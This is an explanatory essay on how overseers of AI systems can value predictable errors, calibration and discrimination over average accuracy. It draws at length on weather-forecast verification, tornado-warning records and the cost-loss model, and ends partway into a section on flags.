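# Is predictable behaviour worth more than average accuracy in an AI that people must oversee?

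## What does an overseer need to know about an AI besides how often it is right?

In human oversight of AI, a person called the overseer decides how an AI system's output is used. For example, a doctor might read an AI's report on a scan before treating the patient, or a programmer might review code an AI wrote before running it. Developers mostly describe their systems by average accuracy, the share of all cases in which the AI is right. But an overseer must decide case by case whether to use the AI's answer. Engineers, psychologists and weather forecasters have developed other measures relevant to that decision, and some AI researchers now argue that an AI whose mistakes people can anticipate is worth more than one that makes fewer mistakes.

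An overseer also needs to know where an AI's errors are likely to fall, because its accuracy rate doesn't help in choosing which answers to check. Two AI assistants might each process 100 expense claims and get 90 right. The first gets all ten foreign-currency claims wrong and every domestic claim right, while the second makes ten errors scattered at random. Once the first assistant's overseer notices this pattern, she can check only the foreign-currency claims and finish with all 100 correct, provided her checks catch the errors. If the second assistant's overseer also checks ten claims, on average he will find one error and miss nine. He would have to check all 100 to be sure of finding every error.

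In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast between two models of equal accuracy. One fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, and the other fails on a different set each run. They argue that only the first permits targeted debugging and safe deployment with guardrails. Failures need to be identifiable as well as fixed for an overseer to anticipate them. Suppose an assistant failed on the same ten claims every time, but those ten had nothing in common that a person could see. The overseer would know what to do if one of those claims came up again, but couldn't tell which new claims the assistant would get wrong.

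Rabanser and colleagues also take from aviation and nuclear engineering the principle that a system with expected failures is preferable to one with rare but unpredictable failures. This is a much stronger claim than the expense example can support, because it would mean accepting more errors to make them predictable, and the two assistants in that example were equally accurate.

### Accept, check or override

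An overseer can accept an output as it stands, check it (spend time finding out whether it is right) or override it and substitute a decision of their own. Experiments often leave out the middle option. In the framework of Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, a person sees a recommendation and either adheres to it or overrides it, which gives four possible outcomes:

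| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer accepts** | appropriate reliance | over-reliance |
| **Overseer overrides** | under-reliance | appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An overseer has to override the right cases, not just the right number of them. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with ten yes-or-no decisions, of which the AI gets seven right. An overseer who accepts everything gets seven correct decisions, and one who overrides everything gets three. An overseer who overrides exactly three, the same number as the AI's errors, gets all ten correct if those three are the errors, but only four if they are three of the AI's correct answers. If the overseer picks the three at random, the expected result is 5.8 correct decisions, which is worse than the seven the AI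 gets with no overseer.

Real overseers can do worse than they would by accepting all of an AI's advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. People who saw only its overall advice followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. They therefore relied on the AI appropriately in 61.8% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting everything. A richer display, with explanations and separate advice for each type of input, raised the figure to 66.9%, but it did so because people accepted more of the advice, both right and wrong. They followed 77.4% of the correct advice and overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice. When an AI is usually right, people can score higher by agreeing with it more often, without judging its advice any better, so studies need to report the two rates separately.

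Reliance rates also depend on which cases they are measured against. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, reports 3.9% for under-reliance and 1.7% for over-reliance, which look like much better rates. Its over-reliance rate is the share of initially correct human answers that people abandoned for a wrong AI answer, so it leaves out people who had no idea and accepted the AI's wrong answer.

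### Consistency, calibration and discrimination

Consistency means giving the same result when the same task is run again with no new information. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's customer-service agent that receives one refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. Two customers in the same position would get different treatment, and an overseer who had watched the agent handle the first could not infer what it would do with the second. (A change of answer because new information has arrived is a revision, and is a different matter.)

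An AI that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent, so consistency does not measure accuracy. More consistency is also not always better. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score high on consistency but work poorly.

The next two measures concern an AI's stated confidence in its answers. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the AI is right. If an AI is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical team whose AI reviews code for bugs. The team blocks any change that the AI flags with more than 85% confidence, and later discovers that flags at 90% confidence are correct only 55% of the time. The threshold is sensible, but the AI's stated confidence overstates its accuracy, so the team has blocked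 dozens of legitimate changes.

However, calibration alone isn't enough for an overseer to know which answers to check. If the second expense assistant, which is right on 90% of claims, attaches "90% confident" to every one, its scores are perfectly calibrated but the same for right and wrong answers. The overseer also needs discrimination, the ability of confidence scores to separate right answers from wrong ones.

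Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, compare two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while the other gives 50% every day. Over time both are calibrated, since it rains on half the days with a 50% forecast, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. They add that a forecaster can guarantee calibration, whatever the weather does, by following a procedure that uses no knowledge of weather. A good calibration score is therefore weak evidence of expertise.

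A third forecaster gives 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. These probabilities are wrong, but they separate rainy days from dry ones perfectly, so anyone who keeps a record will soon learn to read 75% as "it will rain". The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert make the general point that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability (the forecasters' word for calibration) but cannot improve resolution. Resolution is how well forecasts sort cases with different outcomes, and it is closely related to discrimination. The same holds for an AI. If its confidence is too high but is higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones, an overseer can accept the most confident half and check the rest. If its confidence is the same on every answer, rescaling it will not help the overseer choose which to check. Discrimination therefore seems more valuable than calibration for deciding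 what to check, and it is also harder to add afterwards.

### Predictability

Predictability is how well an overseer can tell in advance where the AI will succeed or fail, either from its confidence or from the pattern of its errors. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes the subject as a research field, gives the example of six self-driving cars with the same average performance of 62.5%. The first car's success depends on how winding the road is, and the second's on how foggy it is. A passenger can judge the risk before setting out by checking a map for the first car or looking out of the window for the second. The next two cars depend on both conditions at once, so judging the risk takes more thought but is still manageable. For the last two, no simple formula based on those conditions captures the pattern of successes and failures.

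In the paper's formal definition, predictability depends on who is predicting and what resources they have. A pattern that a large statistical model could extract from a million past trips is useless to a passenger who doesn't have that model. Human overseers have limited memory and patience, so a crude pattern that is easy to state ("not in fog") may be more useful to them than a subtle one that fits better.

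It also matters whether the prediction comes from the AI's stated confidence or from the overseer's experience with it. Rabanser and colleagues score predictability from stated confidence alone. If both expense assistants attached 90% confidence to every claim, they would get identical scores, perfect for calibration and poor for discrimination, even though only the first assistant's overseer knows exactly where it fails. Such scores measure how well the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy, but not whether a person who has worked with the system for a month can anticipate its errors.

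*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that the field should put predictability ahead of performance. By the paper's own definition, though, a system that always fails is as predictable as one that always succeeds. The paper accepts this and recommends looking for the best trade-off between predictability and performance. That position is more defensible than simply putting predictability first, because predictability is useful to an overseer only if the AI is good enough to use in some cases.

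### Trust and reliance

Much of the evidence on how people respond to AI errors concerns trust, which is easy to confuse with reliance. In their influential review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People may also use a system they distrust because they have no alternative. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

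Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much, which they call misuse, and too little, which they call disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

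They also call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do. Calibration in this sense describes the person's trust, not the AI's confidence in its answers. Their concept of functional specificity is more useful here. It is the degree to which a person trusts particular functions of a system rather than the system as a whole. The overseer of the first expense assistant can trust it highly on domestic claims and hardly at all on foreign ones. The second assistant's overseer has no basis for such distinctions and is left with one level of trust for everything.

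Many studies either ask people how much they trust a system or record their behaviour without accounting for whether the AI was right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common behavioural measures with this limitation: the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice, which is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a numerical scale. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Their searches returned 729 results, but only 22 papers remained after they removed reviews, theoretical work and studies that recorded only measures such as agreement or switching. So a finding that people "trusted the consistent AI more" may be sound without showing whether they accepted its good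 answers and caught its bad ones.

### Why compare AI with weather warnings?

Weather services have faced a similar problem for much longer, and they find out soon after each forecast what happened. The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research notes that rain gauges and other instruments make errors too, but forecasters can usually ignore them when they are much smaller than the forecast errors. AI evaluators often can't ignore the errors in their answer keys. Earlier researchers had found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service test that Rabanser and colleagues used. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks, the AI agents looked noticeably better calibrated, because a wrong answer key makes a confident correct solution look overconfident.

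Forecasters also learned early to separate a forecast's quality from its usefulness. The meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished quality, the match between forecast and outcome, from value, the help that the forecast gives someone making a decision. The Joint Working Group's example of high quality with little value is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. (Murphy also used the word "consistency", for agreement between a forecast and the forecaster's own best judgement, which is not the sense used here.)

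The public can ignore a warning, much as an overseer can override an AI, so researchers have been able to use warnings to study how people respond to a source that is sometimes wrong. They describe a warning system by its probability of detection (the share of events it warned of) and its false alarm ratio (the share of its warnings that no event followed). They can then look for a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings because of earlier false alarms.

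The comparison has two limits. One is that the weather does not react to forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this contrast between natural and social forecasting to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it was meant to predict. AI outputs can do the same. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers move to it and make the prediction wrong. Users also change what they ask of an AI as they learn where it succeeds, so an overseer's record of past errors can go out of date in a way that a record of rain forecasts does not.

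The other limit of the weather research is that members of the public usually cannot check a warning before acting on it. A family that hears a tornado warning can shelter or carry on, but it cannot analyse the radar data first. The research therefore tells us much more about accepting and ignoring warnings than about checking them. But the first expense assistant's whole advantage was in checking, because its overseer knew which ten claims to open. If predictable errors help mainly by showing overseers what to check, studies of public warnings will tend to understate the value of predictability.

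## How do weather forecasters score a forecast, and what happens when one score becomes the target?

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. He made 2,803 forecasts over three months, and 96.6% were correct. Critics soon showed that this figure meant very little. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) traces much of modern forecast scoring to the dispute, including several measures that weather services still use.

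Forecasters lay out results like Finley's in a two-by-two table. A hit is a tornado he forecast, and a miss is one he did not. A false alarm is a forecast of a tornado that did not occur, and a correct negative is a correct forecast of no tornado.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| **Finley forecast no tornado** | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
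| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that are hits or correct negatives, which for Finley was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803 = 96.6%. Two months after Finley published his results, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2% without studying the weather. Finley's 100 tornado forecasts had lowered his accuracy because only 28 of them were right. If he had changed them all to "no tornado", he would have lost 28 correct forecasts and gained 72. But only those 100 forecasts could have warned anybody. The same problem can arise with an AI that looks for bugs in code. If 2% of code changes contain a bug and the AI passes every change, it is 98% accurate but finds no bugs.

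Three other scores leave out the correct negatives:

- Probability of detection is hits divided by all tornadoes: 28 / 51 = 55%.
- The false alarm ratio is false alarms divided by all tornado forecasts: 72 / 100 = 72%.
- The critical success index is hits divided by hits, misses and false alarms together: 28 / 123 = 23%.

Gilbert proposed the critical success index himself, under another name, but he wasn't satisfied with it because it depends on how common the event is. It scores Finley's forecasts of no tornado at 96.6%, mostly because tornadoes are rare. In the same year, the logician C. S. Peirce suggested subtracting the share of tornado-free occasions that had a false alarm (72 / 2,752 = 2.6%) from the probability of detection, which gives Finley 52%. Peirce's score is zero for a forecaster who always says "tornado" and for one who never says it.

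The 2.6% in Peirce's calculation is the false alarm rate, and the 72% is the false alarm ratio. The rate is the 72 false alarms divided by the number of occasions without a tornado, while the ratio is the same 72 divided by the number of tornado forecasts. A company could truthfully advertise a false alarm rate below 3% for an AI whose alerts are wrong nearly three times out of four. An overseer deciding what to do about an alert needs the ratio. Even specialists mix up the terms. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) is a correction by researchers who had used the wrong one, and it reports that 10 of 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals also departed from the accepted definitions.

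Another weakness of the false alarm rate for tornadoes is that someone must first define which of the many possible "no" cases to count, as Glahn (2005) notes in *Tornado-Warning Performance in the Past and Future*. Counting every passing shower as a correct negative would make the rate tiny. The false alarm ratio avoids this problem because it counts only warnings.

### Scoring probabilities

Finley's forecasts had only two values, but many modern forecasts give a probability. Forecasters usually score these with the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0.

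Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on ten days and a 20% chance on another ten. It rains on six of the 80% days and two of the 20% days. An 80% forecast has a squared error of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. For a 20% forecast, these are reversed. The squared errors for all 20 days add up to 4.4, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 4.4 / 20 = 0.22.

Murphy showed in 1973 that this score splits into three parts:

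Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event then happened. The 20% forecasts were exactly right, but it rained on only 60% of the 80% days. That is a gap of 0.2 on half the days, so the reliability term is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. (Despite the name, a lower figure is better.)

Resolution is the average squared gap between how often it rained in each group and how often it rained overall. It rained on 60% of the days in one group, 20% in the other, and 40% overall. Each group differs from the overall rate by 0.2, so the resolution is 0.2² = 0.04.

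Uncertainty depends only on the weather. It is the overall frequency of rain multiplied by the frequency of dry days, or 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Combining the parts gives 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22.

The reliability term measures calibration. If the forecaster learned to say 60% instead of 80%, this term would drop to zero and the score would improve to 0.20. A rival who said 40% every day would also be perfectly calibrated, but would have no resolution, because the forecasts wouldn't distinguish one day from another. The rival would score 0.24, which is worse than the overconfident forecaster's score.

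Resolution and discrimination describe nearly the same ability. Researchers measure resolution by grouping the days by forecast and comparing how often it rained, and discrimination by grouping the days by outcome and comparing the forecasts. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the relative operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen rainy day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry one, with ties counting as half. The area is 0.71 in this example, where 0.5 would be no better than chance. Changing the 80% forecasts to 60% would leave it at 0.71, because the forecasts would stay in the same order. For an AI's answers, the area is the probability that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

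Brier scores can mislead people who compare AI systems with different levels of accuracy. The expense assistant that attaches 90% confidence to every claim has a Brier score of 0.09, which looks far better than the rain forecaster's 0.22. But the assistant has no resolution, and its whole score is the uncertainty term, 0.9 × 0.1. CAWCR, an Australian research centre that hosts the Joint Working Group's guide to forecast verification, similarly warns that the rarer a weather event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score with no real skill.

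### Honest scores and useful forecasts

In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), Murphy listed "consistency" with the forecaster's own judgement as a kind of goodness, alongside quality and value. Consistency in this sense is closer to honesty than to repeatability. A forecaster who changed her mind every hour for no reason would still be consistent if she reported each new opinion faithfully.

A scoring rule can encourage or discourage this kind of honesty. Forecasters call a rule proper if they get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score, where lower is better, is proper. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q but states p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Wilson and Ebert, in *What does "hedging" a forecast mean*, describe a forecaster who believes the chance is 50% but issues 20% in the hope of a better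 score. Under the Brier score, this would worsen her expected score from 0.25 to 0.34. Under an improper rule, she would face what *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) calls the "forecaster's dilemma", a choice between an honest forecast and a better score.

Yes-or-no warnings raise a further problem, because the forecaster has to decide how likely an event must be before she warns of it. Wilson and Ebert list the probability at which she should start warning if all she wants is to do well on a particular score:

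| Score | Warn when the probability is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% |
| Probability of detection | 0% |
| False alarm ratio | 100% |
| Critical success index (CSI) | CSI / (1 + CSI), about 19% at Finley's level |

Whoever chooses the score also sets, intentionally or not, how likely an event must be before forecasters warn of it. Forecasters who want the best accuracy will hardly ever warn of tornadoes, since the probability seldom reaches 50%. Those who want the highest probability of detection will warn all the time, and those who want the lowest false alarm ratio will warn only when they are certain.

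The most useful threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which none of these thresholds takes into account. CAWCR gives the example of fog at airports, where failing to forecast fog can be so harmful that forecasters may be justified in deliberately predicting it too often. The Brier score would penalise those forecasts heavily, even though the airport might be better off with them.

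A yes-or-no forecast also hides how sure the forecaster is. Murphy, quoted by Brown in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, called ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency" that generally causes the largest possible loss of quality and value. By that standard, an AI that gives every answer in the same assured tone forecasts its own correctness poorly, however often it is right.

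### False alarms against misses

At a given level of skill, forecasters can reduce false alarms only by accepting more misses. Brooks and Correia (2018) explain this with signal detection theory in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*. They suppose a forecaster reduces everything she knows about a storm to one number, the weight of evidence for a tornado. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to have higher numbers than other storms, but the two groups overlap. The forecaster warns whenever the number is above her threshold.

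In this model, skill is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Better radar or better science can increase it. The threshold is a separate choice, and moving it does not change skill.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 storms, 100 produce tornadoes. The strength of the evidence for a tornado follows a bell curve of the same width for storms with and without tornadoes, but the average is 1.2 standard deviations higher for storms with them. The table gives the results for warning thresholds set 0.7 and 1.1 standard deviations above the average for storms without tornadoes.

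| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 69 | 54 |
| Misses | 31 | 46 |
| False alarms | 218 | 122 |
| Probability of detection | 69% | 54% |
| False alarm ratio | 76% | 69% |

With the higher threshold, forecasters issue 96 fewer false alarms and miss 15 more tornadoes. The number of false alarms falls by 44%, but the false alarm ratio falls by only seven percentage points because the number of hits falls too. The detection rate falls by 15 points. Brooks and Correia calculate that, at about the US Weather Service's level of skill and false alarm ratio in 2008–2011, reducing the false alarm ratio by one point lowers the detection rate by about two points.

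The same choice arises for an AI that flags suspicious transactions or possible tumours. Its developer can report a lower false alarm ratio after an update that only raised the threshold for flagging a case. An overseer who sees only that ratio can't tell whether the AI has improved or just flags fewer cases.

### The record of US tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service has official goals for its three tornado-warning scores. It aims to detect at least 72% of tornadoes, keep the false alarm ratio at or below 71%, and give an average lead time (the time between a warning and the tornado) of at least 13 minutes. Brooks and Correia studied its warnings from 1986 to 2016. Because the official definitions changed in 2007, they applied their own to the whole period and counted a tornado as detected only if a warning came before it formed.

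On that definition, detection rose from 26% in 1986 to 67% in 2002, while the false alarm ratio slowly fell. Better discrimination in the early 1990s most likely came from a new network of weather radars. In the late 1990s forecasters seem to have lowered their threshold, which raised detection a lot but changed the false alarm ratio little. Discrimination improved again in the early 2000s.

The tornado detection rate was 70% in 2011, 63% in 2012, 47% in 2014 and 50% in 2016. Over the same five years, the share of tornadoes with no warning at all rose from 21% to 36%, while the false alarm ratio fell. For warnings issued before a tornado, the average lead time was 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011, with no significant trend, and 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016.

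A later evaluation for the Commerce Department's Inspector General found the same pattern in the service's own figures (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025, *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*). Since the 2011 fiscal year, the service had consistently missed its goals for detection and lead time. But it had met its false-alarm goal in 9 of 12 years, so someone who looked only at false alarms would have thought it was doing well.

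The decline was less severe for the most dangerous tornadoes. Brooks and Correia found it mainly among tornadoes with the two lowest damage ratings, which are by far the most common. Bewley and colleagues found that the service had met its lead-time goal for strong tornadoes (rated 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 5) since 2008. Only about 44 of the 1,400 tornadoes in an average year are that strong, so the national figures mostly reflect weaker ones. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024), in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*, were also concerned that the official targets stay the same however intense the tornado is. Average accuracy can mislead an AI's overseer in the same way if most tasks are minor and a few are critical.

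The official lead time is also hard to interpret. Until 2007, the service counted a tornado with no advance warning as a lead time of zero. Brooks and Correia show that the long rise in average lead time came entirely from forecasters warning of more tornadoes, not from warning earlier. The service now averages the lead time over each minute of a tornado's life, so even a warning issued after touchdown can have a positive lead time. A 16-minute tornado near Dallas in December 2022 had an official lead time of 2.65 minutes, although the warning came seven minutes after it touched down. Bewley and colleagues found that this method gives an average about 12% higher than the older definition, which the service was still using to describe the figure to the public.

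### Did forecasters raise their threshold?

After the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one that devastated Joplin, Missouri, several reviews called for fewer false alarms. Brooks and Correia think forecasters responded by requiring stronger evidence before they issued a warning. That change would lower both the detection rate and the false alarm ratio, and both did fall. A loss of skill should have reduced detection without reducing false alarms.

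They also tested some alternative explanations. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes hardly changed and accounts for less than a tenth of the drop in detection. There were fewer large outbreaks after 2011, and earlier research had found more misses and more false alarms on days without an outbreak. That could help explain the lower detection, but it should also have raised the false alarm ratio. The most persuasive comparison is with the service's severe thunderstorm warnings, which had not come under the same pressure over false alarms. Their performance barely changed in 2012.

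However, forecasters also began issuing most tornado warnings for about 30 minutes instead of 45 in the same year. A tornado that formed 40 minutes after a warning would once have counted as a hit, but now it could be a miss. Brooks and Correia accept that the shorter warnings reduced both detection and lead time. Lead time fell by about the same amount for weak and strong tornadoes, while detection fell mainly for weak ones, which suggests that the two declines had partly different causes. But shorter warnings can't easily explain the drop in false alarms. They give a tornado less time to appear, so on their own they should make false alarms more common.

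A stricter threshold therefore looks like the main reason that detection and false alarms fell together, though shorter warnings also seem to have reduced detection and lead time. The evidence is indirect because Brooks and Correia inferred the threshold from the results and did not study individual warning decisions. Part of their analysis also assumes that a tenth of the storms forecasters consider will produce tornadoes, a figure they call arbitrary, but a second analysis using only hits, misses and false alarms gives a similar result.

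Bewley and colleagues could not determine the cause of the decline themselves and cite Brooks and Correia for the threshold explanation, so they do not provide independent support for it. They also found large differences between local offices with similar numbers of tornadoes, and suggest that experience, training and staffing may contribute. Brooks and Correia's data stop in 2016, so it is less clear why the service kept missing its goals after that.

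People seem to have changed which score they cared about most, and Brooks and Correia remark on how quickly the whole service responded. The existence of a target does not fully explain that response, because the service also had goals for detection and lead time and missed them. Brooks and Correia recommend setting goals for detection and false alarms together, since one threshold affects both. In the example of 1,000 storms, no threshold would meet both official goals, because a forecaster who lowered the false alarm ratio to 71% would detect only about 58% of tornadoes. (The comparison is rough, because the official detection score gives partial credit for late warnings.) Forecasters with two such goals can meet one and miss the other, or improve their skill, which takes much longer.

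Nobody knows whether the change did more good than harm. Fewer false alarms might be worth some extra misses if false alarms make people ignore warnings. The lost lead time may not have mattered much, because earlier research by Simmons and Sutter linked longer lead times to fewer deaths only up to about 15 minutes. In Murphy's terms, the service has detailed records of the quality of its warnings but very little information about their value. Bewley and colleagues found that it had no official measure of lives saved and no data on how the public responds to its warnings. In reply, its parent agency pointed out that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, so a score that counted deaths would depend on very few events.

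### Near misses

Finley counted a tornado forecast as correct only if the funnel cloud's path was clearly inside the district during the forecast period. A tornado just over the boundary made the forecast a false alarm. Modern warnings cover much smaller areas, but each is still scored as either right or wrong. If a tornado passes just outside the warning area, the forecaster can get both a false alarm for the warning and a miss for the tornado.

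The standard score treats a close call like a warning on a night when nothing happened. In *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), Barnes and colleagues argued that this misrepresents both the number of false alarms and the ability of forecasters, and they wanted close calls scored separately. A family that takes shelter and then finds a neighbouring street in ruins is unlikely to think the warning was mistaken.

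CAWCR describes some newer scoring methods that give credit for closeness by counting a forecast as a hit if the event occurs within a set distance, such as 10 or 20 kilometres. It notes that each method assumes something about what makes a forecast useful. An emergency manager deciding where to station ambulances may find 20 kilometres close enough, but a family deciding whether to go down to the basement needs a more exact forecast. A weather service could also inflate its score by widening the distance, so it would need to fix the distance in advance, with a particular user in mind.

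Near misses are common in AI output too. If an AI code reviewer flags line 40 and the bug is on line 42, strict scoring records a false alarm and a miss, but a programmer who looks at line 40 will probably find the bug. But an AI that puts a decimal point one place too far to the right in a prescription has multiplied the dose by ten, even though the text is almost correct. We should therefore judge how near a miss is by what the overseer would do with the output and how much harm would follow if nobody corrected it.

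## When is a less accurate but more predictable AI worth more to its overseer?

Weather forecasters use the cost-loss model to decide when to act on an uncertain forecast. Suppose a council can grit its roads at a cost C, or leave them alone and suffer a loss L if ice forms. If the probability of ice is q, leaving the roads alone costs qL on average, while gritting costs C either way. The council should grit when q is greater than C/L. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces this model back to 1922 and gives estimates of C/L from real decisions, including 0.125 for gritting roads and 0.03 for drying raisins. At 0.125, a council should grit whenever the chance of ice is above one in eight, even if ice probably won't form.

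Because the cost-loss ratio (C/L) varies so much, a probability is useful to more people than a yes or no. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, compared two rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a single high-resolution forecast and an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts that gives a probability of rain. The ensemble was more valuable at every cost-loss ratio. For users with very high or very low ratios, the single forecast was worth no more than knowing how often it usually rains. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar result for AI forecasts one day ahead. The single forecast had value only for ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89.

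An overseer has the same kind of choice about an AI's answer. Checking it takes c minutes, and accepting a wrong answer loses her L minutes. If a check always catches an error and fixing the error takes no time, she should check when the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds c/L. A programmer who needs five minutes to review a change, and would lose 100 minutes to a bug, should review any change with more than a 5% chance of containing one.

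To use this rule selectively, she needs probabilities that vary from answer to answer. If she knows only the AI's average accuracy, every answer looks equally risky, and under the rule she would check all of them or none.

### Two agents and 1,000 tasks

Suppose an overseer has 1,000 tasks to give to one of two AI agents, and checking a task costs 1 unit. Agent A gets 50 tasks wrong and gives no useful warning of which ones. Agent B gets 100 wrong, but it flags 150 tasks for checking, and those include all 100 errors.

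Agent A's overseer can accept everything, which costs 50L, or check everything, which costs 1,000. Agent B's overseer checks the 150 flagged tasks, which costs 150. The two agents cost the same when L is 3, and B is cheaper whenever L is higher. Once L reaches 20, B saves 850, although it makes twice as many errors.

However, flags are unlikely to catch every error. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten AI agents that work through a computer's command line. When an agent's own checks reported an error, the report was right 92.65% of the time on average, but many wrong results went unreported.

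If B's 150 flags catch only 60 of its 100 errors, checking only the flagged tasks costs 150 + 40L. B is then better only when L is between 15 and 21.25. Below 15, the 150 checks cost more than the ten extra errors that A lets through. Above 21.25, checking the other 850 tasks costs less than missing 40 errors, so the overseer checks everything and both agents cost 1,000. If the flags catch only 50 errors, B is never better, because its overseer makes 150 checks and still lets through as many errors as A makes in total.

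The table gives the cost of each agent if its overseer always chooses the cheapest policy, including ignoring the flags or checking everything.

| Cost of an uncaught error (L) | Agent A | Agent B, flags catch all 100 | Agent B, flags catch 60 | Agent B, flags catch 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 500 | 150 | 550 | 650 |
| 18 | 900 | 150 | 870 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 150 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

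More generally, suppose A makes E errors in N tasks, and B flags F tasks but leaves U errors unflagged. B is better when L/c is between F/(E − U) and (N − F)/U. This is possible only if B has a lower error rate on its unflagged tasks than A has on all its tasks, which is a demanding condition. When B flags 60 of its errors, a flagged task is more than eight times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, but B is still better only in a narrow range of L/c.

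Assuming that repairs are free also favours B. If fixing an error costs as much as five checks, B's total with perfect flags rises to 650, and B is better only if L exceeds 13. The example also treats each decision separately, but a third of B's flags are false alarms, and an overseer may eventually stop following the flags. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* extends the cost-loss model with a penalty for trust lost in this way.

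### Flags in practice

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured something close to this trade-off on document tasks like those financial firms do. AI tools that only did the task got 96.2% of items right, while tools that also had to cite sources and state their confidence got 94.8%. Ahuja estimates that to keep the remaining errors below 1%, reviewers would have to check everything from the plain tools but only 49% of the output from the less accurate ones. If exactly 1% of items stayed wrong, the less accurate tools would be the better choice when an uncaught error costs between about 17 and 51 times as much as a check.

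The study was small, and the 1% limit held in only 17 of 20 cases. The 100% figure is also more an assumption than a finding, because Ahuja lets reviewers choose what to check only by stated confidence. The plain tools made no errors when extracting fixed fields from documents, but got 17% of items wrong when reconciling accounts. A reviewer who noticed that could skip checking the extraction work without any confidence scores.

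An AI can also flag a task by declining to answer it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling an AI to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. To match the overseer's rule, t should be 1 − c/L. If an error is ten times as bad as a check (L = 10c), t is 90% and a wrong answer loses nine points.

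OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its models on a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. The newer model is slightly less accurate and makes far fewer errors, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, so an overseer with much at stake would still have to check them all. The difference can be very small among stronger models. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on a knowledge test, but GPT-6 Astra leads by 44 to 43 on an index that also takes wrong answers into account.

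### The most that flags can be worth

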